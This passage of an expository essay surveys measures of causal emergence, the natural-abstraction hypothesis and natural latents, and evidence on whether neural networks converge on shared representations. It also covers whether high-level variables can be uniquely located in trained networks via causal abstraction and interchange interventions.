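Even among closed groupings, the revised theory can give credit to many partitions. With uniform interventions at each level, merging just two states in one block of the two-block chain raises the score from 0.333 to 0.351, so this partition gets credit. There are 12 such pairs, and by symmetry they all give the same result. If we continue merging within the blocks, at least 211 of the 4,140 partitions have a positive gain, including the full list of states. The partition into two blocks has the largest gain, 0.42, but the theory also credits many partitions that are only intermediate steps toward it.

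Jansma and Hoel can avoid this by designing the system. They build chains out of cycles in which the system stays in its current state with probability 0.2 and otherwise moves to the next. Merging states simplifies a cycle's behaviour only if the whole cycle is merged. In their examples, only one of the 877 partitions adds anything. So the number of levels that add something under the theory does reflect the dynamics, though such a level need not be one anybody would want to use.

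### Wholes, parts and blocks

A different approach asks whether a macroscopic variable carries information that none of the parts carries alone. Fernando Rosas and several other researchers developed it in 2020 with information decomposition, a way of dividing what several variables tell us about another. Information is redundant if more than one variable provides it, unique if only one does, and synergistic if it is available only from the variables together. One of their tests for a macroscopic variable V uses the difference

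Ψ = I(V; V′) − Σ I(Xⱼ; V′),

where V′ is the next value of V and the sum runs over the parts X₁, X₂ and so on. If Ψ is positive, V predicts its own future better than the parts do when we consider them one at a time and add up the results.

Suppose someone tosses three coins repeatedly, and the number of heads is either even every time or odd every time. We can't work out which from any single coin, so one coin gives no information about whether the next number will be even. If the two cases are equally common, knowing whether the present number is even gives one bit of information about the next, and Ψ is 1. Ψ isn't divided by a logarithm. McKenzie reports that the definition doesn't depend on a method of coarse-graining, although in practice someone has to supply V before applying the test.

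The distribution of states still matters. If every run starts with an even number of heads, V never varies and Ψ is zero, even though the rule for tossing the coins is the same. Hoel objects to the approach for this reason. He points out that in a ring of gates that each copy the one before, mutual information depends entirely on how varied the starting states are, even if every gate works perfectly.

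Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, avoid the problem by setting the inputs uniformly at random. This makes the inputs independent, so there is no redundancy, and the synergy of two inputs is their joint effective information (EI) minus the EI of each. But this method again relies on a chosen intervention distribution, and its result also depends on what we count as an input.

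For example, let a lamp be on when exactly one of two switches is up. We learn nothing about the lamp from either switch alone, but we get one bit from both together, all of it synergy. We could describe the same four positions by two other variables, whether the first switch is up and whether the switches match. The second variable alone gives the whole bit, so the synergy is zero. We have good physical reason to treat the switches as the parts, since we can move one without touching the other. But we know that from how the device is built, since the list of four states and their effects is the same in both descriptions.

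Liang Chen (2025), in *A Law of Emergence*, looks for the best scale in systems with local interactions, such as magnets. He divides a grid into square blocks, uses the average in each block as the macroscopic variable, and measures the EI per block. An intervention fixes the averages and leaves everything else as random as possible. Larger blocks average out more noise, but within one time step an influence can't travel across a very large block. In d dimensions, Chen derives a lower bound on the EI per block of the form

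½ log₂(1 + C s² ℓᵈ),

where ℓ is the width of a block, C is a constant and s measures how strongly the block responds. The factor ℓᵈ grows with the block, while s eventually shrinks faster, so the bound peaks at an intermediate width.

Chen tested the idea on a simulated magnet of 64 by 64 spins. The first two columns of the table give his results, rounded. In the other columns, we multiply those results by the number of blocks.

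| Block size | EI per block (bits) | Number of blocks | Sum over blocks (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 0.03 | 4,096 | 121 |
| 2 × 2 | 0.20 | 1,024 | 202 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.69 | 256 | 175 |
| 8 × 8 | 1.32 | 64 | 84 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.46 | 16 | 23 |
| 32 × 32 | 1.08 | 4 | 4 |

The best width is 16 when the measure is calculated per block, but two when it is added up over the whole magnet. An experimenter with one magnetic probe might care about the per-block figure, while someone who can set every block at once would care about the total. Chen calls the measure "experimenter-centric" and expects the best width to depend on how far ahead the experimenter wants to control the system. The peak is much less clear in his second test, a simulation of 400 agents that leave trails for each other. The highest value there is 0.86 bits and the next highest is 0.76, each with a standard error of 0.05.

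### Starting from an effect

All of these measures need either a distribution over causes or some rule for comparing descriptions of different sizes. Causal feature learning, a method that Krzysztof Chalupka and his colleagues introduced in 2015, needs neither for its basic definition. It puts two microscopic causes x and x′ in the same group if and only if

P(effect | do(x)) = P(effect | do(x′))

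for every value of the effect. These are probabilities of effects given interventions, so it doesn't matter how often anyone makes each intervention, as long as we can find out what each one does.

The method requires someone to choose the effect first. In the two-block chain, if the effect is which block comes next, the method groups the states into the two blocks. If the effect is the next toss of one of the coins in the equivalent device, all eight states give heads with probability 1/2, so they all go into one group. Both groupings are correct and follow from the transition matrix once the effect is chosen, but that choice depends on what the observer wants to predict. Exactly equal probabilities are rare outside such examples, so in practice an investigator also needs to choose a tolerance for treating them as equal.

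The philosopher Stephen Yablo reached a similar view from the problem of how mental states can cause anything if brain states are already enough to produce the same effects. He argued in 1992 that a cause should be proportional to its effect: it should include what the effect required and leave out what made no difference. In his best-known example, a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's scarlet color was enough to make the pigeon peck, but the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson one too, so the triangle's redness is the better candidate for the cause. If the pigeon had been trained to peck only at scarlet things, redness would be too broad.

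*What is Stochastic Supervenience?* (2025) applies proportionality to systems whose microstates fix only the probabilities of macroscopic outcomes. A full microscopic description determines those probabilities, but it includes too much detail to show which features we would need to change. Proportionality explains what was right in Hoel's thermostat example, since the temperature leaves out only what makes no difference to the reading. This explanation doesn't assume that the temperature has more causal power than the molecules, and it doesn't need a score that ranks levels without reference to an effect. To explain the path of one molecule near the thermostat, we would need nearly everything that the temperature leaves out.

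Under proportionality, we ignore differences that have no influence on the effect, but many differences have a small influence. David Kinney and David Watson argued in 2020 that causal feature learning sometimes keeps distinctions a decision-maker doesn't need and sometimes merges states the decision-maker needs to tell apart. They proposed a version in which an agent's utilities help set the grain.

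The leaky version of the eight-state chain shows why utilities matter. State 7 moves to state 8 with probability 1%, and states 1 to 6 never do. Suppose we can pay £1 a step to insure against a loss that we would suffer if the chain moved to state 8. If the loss is £50, the expected loss from state 7 is 50p, so the insurance isn't worth buying there, and we have no reason to distinguish state 7 from states 1 to 6. If the loss is £500, the expected loss is £5, and we should buy insurance in state 7 but not in the other six. The transition matrix and the effect are the same in both cases.

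## Will different learners arrive at the same high-level variables?

Nearly every observer may arrive at the same grouping even if the grouping depends on the observer. In the eight-state chain, for example, observers who could see quite different things all separated {1–7} from {8}. Such agreement is weaker than objective privilege, since observers may agree only because they have similar senses or goals. But it would often be enough in practice. Two doctors discussing a patient's temperature need to mean the same thing by the word, whether or not temperature is objectively privileged.

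### Information that reaches distant places

John Wentworth has built a research programme on the idea that different observers will mostly arrive at the same abstractions. He argues that in everyday life, abstraction usually means summarising the information in one part of the world that is relevant far away. *Natural Abstractions* (Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, 2023), a review and critique of the programme, gives the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs to know the cat's position and direction, but not how each of the cat's hairs is moving, because noise washes out such small effects before they reach the mouse. An animal with quite different goals would also do well to track the cat's position and ignore its hairs.

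LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction*, a wiki entry on a forum for AI alignment research, describes the natural abstraction hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a short summary of most systems contains the information relevant far away from the system, and these summaries are the concepts that people typically use. The hypothesis also holds that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same concepts.

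Jenner and colleagues read the hypothesis as implying that useful concepts are fairly distinct. We could describe a gear by its rotation speed, its temperature or any weighted sum of the two. The weighted sums form a continuous range, but hardly anyone has a use for them. A general-purpose mind should also be able to learn concepts it lacks, as someone who has never seen snow learns the concept from very few examples.

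The programme's early telephone theorem concerns information that passes through many stages, as in the children's game. If each state in a sequence X₁, X₂, X₃, ... depends only on the one before, the mutual information I(X₁; Xₙ) can't increase with n, because information about X₁ reaches each stage only through the previous one. It also can't fall below zero, so it must level off. From then on, each stage passes on almost all the information about X₁ that it received.

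If the eight-state chain is equally likely to start in any state, its state after one step contains 0.54 bits of information about where it started, namely whether it was in {1–7} or in {8}. Its state after a million steps contains the same 0.54 bits. In the chain of magnetic spins, by contrast, no information survives over long distances at any temperature above absolute zero.

Jenner and colleagues object that the theorem describes only the infinite limit, whereas most concepts are useful at moderate distances. A gear's speed, for example, matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. The same problem arises with the leaky version of the eight-state chain, where about 0.30 bits survive after 100 steps, about 0.05 after 1,000, and none in the limit. The partition {1–7}, {8} therefore doesn't count as an abstraction of this chain in the limit, though anyone using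 the chain for a few hundred steps would want it.

### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) needs only two parts of a system, X₁ and X₂, such as the left and right halves of a box of gas. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions.

- Mediation: once we know Λ, the parts are independent, so learning more about one tells us nothing more about the other. In symbols, P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) P(x₂ | λ).
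- Redundancy: we can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Either condition is easy to meet without the other. A complete description of the left half of the gas mediates, because once we have it there is nothing more to learn from the left half. A constant, such as the number 5, is redundant, because we know it without looking at either half. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. Either half gives the same reading, and once we know the temperature, the details of one half are almost no help in predicting the details of the other.

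The main theorem is that if a variable M mediates between the parts, and we can recover a variable R from either part, then M determines R. The proof is short when the variables have discrete values.

1. Since R is redundant, R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).
2. Fix a value m of M. Given m, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
3. The probability that both of them equal some value r is therefore P(r | m)². But they are the same variable, so this probability is also P(r | m).
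4. Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares. Given m, then, R has a single value with certainty, which means that R is a function of M.

Let Λ be a natural latent. Because Λ is redundant, every mediator determines it. Because Λ is also a mediator, it determines every redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same parts therefore determine each other, so they define the same partition and differ only in their labels.

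The eight-state chain has an exact natural latent between its present state and its next one, namely whether the chain is in {1–7} or in {8}. We can read this from either state (redundancy), and once we know it, the exact present state doesn't help predict the next (mediation). Of the chain's 878 closed partitions, only this one meets both conditions. The finer ones fail redundancy, because the next state doesn't reveal whether the chain was in state 1 or state 2, and the partition that merges all the states fails mediation. The result is the same for any probability of starting in state 8 other than 0 or 1. This is a clear improvement on the measures of causal emergence, whose scores for the same chain depended on that probability.

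Few systems have an exact natural latent. The parts must share some quantity that is always exactly equal in both, and must have nothing else in common. The leaky chain fails this test because state 8 can now follow state 7. Wentworth and Lorell therefore prove an approximate version. Suppose that M leaves a mutual information of at most ε_med bits between the parts, and that either part alone leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about R. Then

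H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

In the leaky chain, someone who sees only the next state has about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about which group the chain was in, {1–7} or {8}. So any variable that makes the present and next states fully independent can leave at most about 0.02 of the group's 0.54 bits of entropy undetermined.

A coin with an unknown bias shows why the choice of parts matters. Suppose we flip it 1,000 times and treat the first 500 flips and the last 500 as the two parts. Given the bias, the halves are independent, so the bias mediates exactly. Each half also gives an estimate of the bias with a standard error of at most √(0.25/500) ≈ 0.022. That is easily precise enough to distinguish a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from a fair one, but not to give the bias to three decimal places, so only a rounded bias is close to redundant. If we flip the coin just twice and treat each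 flip as a part, redundancy fails badly, because a single flip gives very little information about the bias.

Wentworth and Lorell give a similar numerical example. Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. At first, she considers every bias equally likely. Someone who sees only one batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The theorem implies that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

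### What the theorem guarantees

Wentworth and Lorell apply the theorem to two agents, Alice and Bob, who have learned different models of the same observations. Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever mediating latent he uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can be sure of this if and only if her latent is natural. If it is natural, the theorem above gives the guarantee. For the converse, suppose Bob uses all of X₁ or all of X₂ as his latent, which is allowed because each mediates. Alice's latent must be a function of his in either case, so it must be a function of each of X₁ and X₂ separately, which is the redundancy condition.

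The guarantee depends on strong premises. Alice and Bob must already make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and divide their observations into the same parts. Bob's latent must also explain everything that links those parts.

In the argon example, Alice and Bob don't make all the same observations. Suppose a well-mixed box contains an unknown proportion of A2. Alice can measure the proportion in either half of the box, so for her it is approximately a natural latent. Bob can't measure it, and the theorem doesn't imply that he has a corresponding variable. They can still agree about temperature, which both can measure.

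Even when the premises hold, Bob may not use Alice's variable. If he tracks every molecule, temperature is a function of his latent, but he may never calculate it. The calculation might also be impractical. Jenner and colleagues had already raised this problem in 2023, using the example of a one-way permutation, which scrambles data in a way that is easy to carry out but infeasible to reverse. The scrambled data contain all the information in the original, so two agents could share all their information about a concept and still be unable to translate it.

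Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents will tend to use natural latents anyway. An agent with limited memory will want the smallest variable that links its observations, and an agent with unreliable inputs will want variables it can estimate from more than one source. This is plausible, but they offer it as an intuition. Jenner and colleagues had earlier pointed out that the programme lacked a theorem showing that evolution or training produces minds with the same abstractions. The 2025 result concerns translation between latents, not which latents a mind will learn.

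### Pressure or the position of one molecule

Suppose Dana cares only about where one molecule in a box of gas will be tomorrow. Pressure seems useless to her. If we group the microstates by pressure, and separately by the position of her molecule, knowing a microstate's group in one partition tells us essentially nothing about its group in the other. So pressure looks natural only to people who already care about something like pressure.

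A defender of the hypothesis can answer that Dana should use pressure, volume and temperature like everyone else. Collisions amplify small errors so quickly that no realistic measurement today will help her predict the molecule's position tomorrow. She can predict as much about tomorrow's gas from the usual variables as from anything else she can measure, even though she can infer little more about the molecule than that it will be somewhere in the box.

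This answer depends on what Dana can measure, because her sensors determine which macrostates are candidates and she can choose only which of them to ignore. The defender must therefore concede that an observer with different sensors starts with different candidates and may end up with different summaries. Shalizi and Moore found something similar for observers who start from different variables.

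Capable agents can extend their sensors. People can't see most infrared light, so they built thermal cameras. An agent that doesn't yet know what it will need, like a player who learns how to win a game only near the end, has good reason to collect resources, tools and general knowledge first. Two agents that keep adding instruments could end up able to track nearly the same macrostates, however different they were at the start.

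This makes convergence more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A realistic environment contains far more useful variables than a box of gas, and an agent with limited memory will learn the small fraction that serves its own goals. An agent may also have final goals that involve distinctions nobody else needs. A zoologist could know a great deal about animals without sorting them into kosher and non-kosher, unless they had to deal with people who make that distinction.

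We might try to remove the observer by calling a partition natural if it helps to predict or control many other partitions. One objection is that for any partition, however odd, we can construct just as many others that depend on it. This is exactly right for some systems, such as one with eight equally likely states, each of which leads with certainty to a different next state. There are many ways to split these states into two groups of four. Relabelling the states can turn any of these splits into any other without changing the complete list of partitions, so every such split helps to predict exactly the same number of later partitions.

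The objection fails when the dynamics erase distinctions between states. In the original eight-state chain, the partition {1–7}, {8} keeps everything about the present state that helps predict later states, however those are grouped, and no other split into two groups does. Most details of a gas also soon stop mattering, but only to observers who can't measure or calculate precisely enough, because the laws of classical mechanics are reversible. For a gas, the convergence argument therefore requires observers to have limited precision, as everyone we are likely to meet does.

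### Which parts, and which concepts?

Natural latents also depend on how we divide a system into parts. Jenner and colleagues imagine two particles on a line that are always on the same side of zero. If the parts are the two positions, each reveals which side the particles are on, so that information is redundant. We can describe the same particles equally well by their centre of mass and the displacement between them. The centre of mass still reveals the side, but the displacement doesn't, so the information is no longer redundant.

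One answer is that physics favours some divisions over others. Things interact mainly with what is near them, and we sense the world region by region, so variables that combine five distant regions would be a strange choice. Locality helped with the chain of spins, whose order we could recover from the correlations. But locality doesn't rule out every alternative. Physicists often describe a large group of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it, and each of these variables depends on the positions of all the particles.

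Properties that depend on how the parts fit together are harder to accommodate. An individual atom doesn't reveal whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, so being a dog isn't redundant across atoms. Dividing the system into different parts sometimes helps. Many tissue samples contain the animal's DNA, and every frame of a film may show that it is a dog. But in a precisely built machine, the position of any one component may be compatible with several states of the whole. Health seems more like the state of such a machine than like temperature, since healthy tissue in one place doesn't rule out a clot in another.

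The theorems also don't establish how common natural latents are. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that some systems have none, even approximately. If we assume that a small summary of each part contains everything relevant to the others, we assume much of what the hypothesis was meant to explain. We can loosen the conditions until concepts like "window" and "tree" qualify as natural abstractions, but then a vast number of abstractions may qualify. Which ones a mind uses could then depend mainly on its structure, training and goals.

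### Do neural networks agree?

Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what it might refer to. This is good evidence that humans share concepts, but humans also share a type of brain and a set of senses. Artificial neural networks are a more varied group of learners. For each input, a network computes long lists of numbers, called representations, and tends to give similar lists to inputs it treats as similar.

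In 2024, Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow and learn from more data, even if some learn from text and others from images. In one test, they gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to a vision model and the images' captions to a language model. For each image and its caption, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many were the same. Better language models had more neighbours in common with vision models. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) also supports convergence, reporting that vision and language models share a semantic structure that reflects subtle distinctions in human judgments.

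Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can look more alike for reasons that have nothing to do with the world. Larger networks often represent each input with a longer list of numbers, which can produce higher similarity scores by chance. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other, and deeper networks offer more chances of a lucky match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the data so that captions no longer belonged to their images, then counted only similarity above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores.

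Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. When they measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall arrangement of the data in two models, the correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When they measured it by shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are becoming more alike in which items they place close together, but not in how close they place them.

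But "close together" is a loose standard with only 1,024 items. Ten neighbours are then the nearest 1%, and two models may share a neighbour because the collection contains nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the original items as queries but let the models search much larger collections. The table gives the average overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's.

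| Items in the collection | Overlap among the ten nearest neighbours | Overlap for the single nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 13.5% | 5.8% |
| 15 million | 0.8% | 0.1% |

The bottom row is still far above chance, but it is a long way from a shared representation. Two vision models, or two language models, still had an overlap of 35% to 62% with larger collections, so collection size doesn't make all models disagree. Given a picture of a car, a vision model may find another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car. Both are good matches, but by different standards of similarity. The overlap between vision and language stays stable as the collection grows if the neighbourhood always covers the nearest 1% of it.

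Koepke and colleagues also used 55 language models to test whether the original trend continues. When they measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent models no longer became more similar to vision models as they improved. The trend partly continued when they used two tests closer to ordinary language prediction. Longer captions increased the similarity, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words, so a lack of detail in the captions doesn't explain the remaining gap.

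These results count against a single shared representation, but they are less damaging to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which concerns high-level concepts and so depends more on agreement about categories than on agreement about which of two cars is more like a third. Koepke and colleagues tested categories with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They averaged the representations in each class and compared how the models arranged the classes. The correlation between vision and language was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the two vision models that agreed least. That is a lot of agreement between a model trained only on pictures and one trained only on text.

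Some similarity between networks doesn't come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) examines language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Untrained models, whose parameters are random, had a CKA similarity score of 0.864, while trained ones scored 0.612. Part of the higher score may be the chance similarity that Gröger and colleagues describe, and part may come from giving networks of similar design the same text. A high score therefore doesn't show that two networks have discovered the same facts about the world. The paper concludes that trained models represent their inputs in similar ways but reason about them differently.

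Jenner and colleagues mention even clearer differences among small networks trained on an algebra task. The networks learned different representations even when they had the same design and received the same data in the same order.

### A shared world or shared data?

The models may agree about categories because the world contains natural categories that any good learner will find, or because they learned the categories from us. People photograph things that interest them, with cameras that record roughly the light human eyes can see, and they write about the same things. A vision model and a language model could both learn the category of cars because people photograph and discuss cars as a category. Koepke and colleagues likewise say we should expect overlapping internet data to produce agreement on broad categories.

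A supporter of the first explanation can reply that networks will converge once they learn from a wide enough range of data, including satellite images, medical scans and protein structures. But people also designed the satellites and scanners and decided where to point them. It is also unclear whether more data would lead to one set of concepts. Physicists use different theories at different scales, and they can't always get from one to another by a smooth change of scale. A network that learned only from simulations of galaxies or quantum systems might develop variables we have no words for.

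The comparisons between vision and language models can't show whether natural categories or human data explain the agreement, because both kinds of model learned from material that people produced. A better test would compare learners with different sensors, data and tasks. Much of the agreement should survive if natural categories explain it, but if human data do, it should weaken as the learners' data have less in common.

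Both explanations predict that models trained on human pictures and text will share many of our categories. Their predictions differ for AI systems that gather their own data, with instruments and goals unlike ours. If shared data are the main cause, those systems could use quite different high-level variables, even if they predict the world very well.

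## Can a high-level variable be located uniquely inside a trained network?

We can also look for high-level variables inside a single network. Its microstate on a given input is its list of activations, the numbers that its artificial neurons produce. A researcher can read every activation and set any of them to a different value. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that only computing power limits what researchers can observe or change in such a system. If systems determine their own high-level variables, a network is therefore a good place to find them, and a failure to find them couldn't be blamed on poor instruments.

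### Matching interventions

Suppose we suspect that a network solves a task by following a simple algorithm. We can treat both as causal models, in which a fixed rule sets each variable's value based on other variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if corresponding interventions on the two have matching effects.

Rubenstein and colleagues gave an early definition in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017). It uses a map τ from states of the detailed model L to states of the simple model H, and a map ω from interventions on L to interventions on H. For every allowed intervention i, they require that

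τ(result of running L under i) = result of running H under ω(i).

This is the closure condition with interventions in place of time steps. It requires that we get the same answer whether we translate before or after running the model.

The condition is easy to meet. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes a case where deleting a causal link from the high-level model does not violate it. Rubenstein and colleagues offer no criterion for choosing among the transformations that meet the condition, and write that there is no such thing as a "correct" model.

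Beckers and Halpern tightened the definition in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018). They derive ω from τ, so nobody can choose the two maps separately to make them fit. In their strictest version, constructive abstraction, each high-level variable also has its own non-overlapping block of low-level variables. Low-level variables that correspond to nothing in the algorithm can stay outside the blocks.

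### A network that compares pairs

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small network they built by hand. It receives two pairs of inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, x₄, which we can take to be 0 or 1. It should output yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one does. The obvious algorithm uses one intermediate variable, B₁, to record whether the first pair matches, and another, B₂, to record whether the second does. It outputs yes if B₁ = B₂.

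The network works like this:

1. The four neurons in the first layer compute max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁), max(0, x₃ − x₄) and max(0, x₄ − x₃). The first two add up to p, which is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't. The other two add up to q, which does the same for the second pair.
2. The neurons in the second layer compute max(0, p − q), max(0, q − p), p and q.
3. The output is max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q)), where 0 means yes and anything higher means no.

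If both pairs match, the output is 0. If neither does, the expression inside the brackets is −1.98, so the output is again 0. If only one pair matches, the output is 0.01. The first two neurons in the first layer form the block for B₁, the other two form the block for B₂, and the second layer has no block.

We can test this with an interchange intervention, which copies part of the network's activity from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base). Suppose the base input is 0, 0, 0, 1. Only the first pair matches, so the network answers no. We then run the network on a source input whose first pair is 0, 1, copy the activations in the B₁ block into the base run, and let that run finish. Now p and q are both 1, and the network answers yes. The algorithm also answers yes if we set B₁ to "doesn't match" and leave B₂ unchanged. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share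 of such interventions in which the network and the algorithm agree. Guessing would score about 50% on a question with two equally common answers.

The test distinguishes a place where the network uses a variable from a place where we can merely read it. We can also read whether the first pair matches from the third neuron in the second layer. B₁ and B₂ can each have two values in the base run, and B₁ can have two in the source run, which gives eight cases. Swapping the first-layer block gives the right answer in all eight. Swapping only the third neuron in the second layer gives the right answer in five, and in four of those the swap changes nothing.

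### Maps that do the work themselves

In trained networks, high-level variables seldom correspond to separate groups of neurons. When Geiger and several co-authors trained a network on the same task, no grouping of its neurons into blocks matched the variables. They found the variables after rotating the space of activations, so that each variable corresponded to directions in that space rather than to particular neurons. Their method, distributed alignment search, has four steps.

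1. Take the activations h at some layer and apply an invertible map φ to get new coordinates, z = φ(h).
2. Assign some of these coordinates to a variable in the algorithm, and copy their values from a source run into the base run.
3. Apply the inverse map φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into activations, and let the network finish.
4. Adjust φ until the network's answers agree with the algorithm's as often as possible, then measure the accuracy on new swaps.

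*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that swapping individual neurons is the special case in which φ is the identity map. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be a rotation, and more flexible maps can produce strange results.

Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for the same task. Its variable D₁ records whether the first pair matches, and D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output copies D₂, so nothing depends on D₁. But if we choose new coordinates, where z₁ is D₁ and z₂ records whether D₁ and D₂ are equal, then z₁ equals B₁ and z₂ equals B₂ on every ordinary run.

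If we swap z₁ and keep z₂, the inverse map has to return values of D₁ and D₂ that fit both. It must set D₂ to yes exactly when z₁ and z₂ are equal, so the map itself carries out the last step of the algorithm, which the circuit was supposed to perform. The accuracy over all swaps is therefore 100%, although D₁ had no effect on anything in the original circuit. By contrast, if we code D₁ and D₂ as +1 and −1, every rotation of them gets some swaps wrong.

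### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this can happen in almost any network. If φ can be any invertible map at each layer, then every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task, provided that four further assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
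- Two different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would produce it.
- The network is big enough for the algorithm's variables to fit into it in the right order, with at least one spare neuron in each layer.

Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption almost certainly holds for untrained transformers, the usual design for language models. They also tested their small trained network on 1.28 million inputs and found no violations. The third assumption can fail in principle, but language models seem able to produce nearly every word in their vocabulary.

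The proof builds the map in stages.

1. The inputs, and all the swaps between them, produce only countably many sets of activations. There are uncountably many real numbers, so we can choose φ to give each set of activations its own value in every single coordinate.
2. Any one coordinate then contains everything there is to know about the input, including the value of each variable in the algorithm. We can therefore assign any coordinate to any variable.
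3. A swap combines coordinates from different runs, which usually gives a combination that no input produces on its own. We are still free to decide which activations φ⁻¹ should turn this combination into.
4. We work out the algorithm's answer for that swap and choose unused activations that make the network give the same answer. We never run out, because small enough changes to such activations leave the answer the same.

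Geiger and colleagues regard this as similar to Putnam's argument about the rock but stronger, because it holds even under the kind of causal requirements that Chalmers added. Sutter and colleagues call the construction an extreme form of overfitting, since the map must contain complete information about the network and the algorithm. The theorem doesn't imply that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples.

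A network with three layers of 16 neurons was trained on the task with two pairs until it was right more than 99% of the time. With learned linear maps, the accuracy for B₁ and B₂ fell substantially at the third layer, which seemed to show where in the network the variables were. With learned non-linear maps, the accuracy was close to perfect at every layer, so it no longer indicated where the variables were. Non-linear maps even reached more than 80% accuracy in networks with random parameters, which hadn't learned the task.

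For one algorithm, which copies the first of the four items and does all the comparing in a single later step, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. A non-linear map could reach 99% on a training set of 1,000 swaps, but no more than 55% on one of 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small to represent the complicated function in the proof.

They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, using models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to finish sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The two smaller models never learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with them anyway. Before training, when the parameters of all the models were random, the accuracy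 was 100%. (In a repeat with five other random starting points for the largest model, the search failed for one of them.)

In the most direct test, Sutter and colleagues used networks they had trained to use a known algorithm. Let A, B and C record whether each of three pairs of inputs matches. The first algorithm computes "A and B" and "B and C", and outputs yes if either is true. The second computes "A or C", and outputs yes if this and B are both true. The two algorithms always give the same output but have different intermediate variables. In a network that used the first algorithm, linear maps gave perfect accuracy for the first at the layer containing its variables, and about 75% for the second. In a network that used the second, they gave perfect accuracy for the second and about 65% for the first. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly in both networks.

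### What would justify linear maps?

Linear maps pass this test because they are so limited. Sutter and colleagues' linear maps on 16 neurons have only 120 adjustable numbers, far too few to store the answers to a million swaps. They also can't carry out a missing step of the algorithm, the way the map for D₁ and D₂ did. When a linear map gets high accuracy, most of that accuracy should therefore come from the network. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own ability as training went on, while the most complex non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task, so they do contribute some of the accuracy.

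We also need a reason to think that the network stores its variables linearly. The best one is that each layer processes the previous layer's activations largely by multiplying them by a matrix, so later layers can easily use information that lies along a direction. If we choose linear maps for this reason, the choice comes at least partly from the network, not just from us.

The evidence that networks store variables linearly is mixed. Geiger and colleagues list many tasks on which researchers have found variables with linear maps, including arithmetic and factual recall, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) still uses linear maps to study how the language model Llama does addition. But small recurrent networks that learn to repeat a sequence store each symbol's position in the size of a vector, and no linear map separates the positions. When Geiger and colleagues wrote, nobody had found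 a non-linear variable of this kind in a large language model, but most of the searches had used linear maps, which weakens the evidence. Sutter and colleagues ask how methods that assume variables are linear could test that assumption.

Where we locate a variable may also depend on which coordinates we start from. We can rewrite a network in terms of new variables that preserve every cause and effect but turn straight lines into curves. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) shows that an abstraction carries over to the rewritten network. We therefore can't use matching interventions to determine which block of variables holds a concept, and someone who began with the rewritten network would have different linear maps. We have a good reason to prefer the original activations, since they are the numbers the computer calculates. But this is a fact about how people built the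 network, and we can't recover it from the pattern of causes and effects alone.

A less rigid approach is to allow non-linear maps but penalize their complexity. In the largest Pythia model, small non-linear maps failed early in training and worked perfectly later, so the complexity a map needs is some evidence of what the network has learned. But to choose a single variable, we would have to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a given increase in complexity. Researchers debated the same trade-off for probes, small models that learn to read a variable from a network's activations, and proposed several ways to make it but never settled on one. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers will have to decide case by case.

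### Which inputs count as new?

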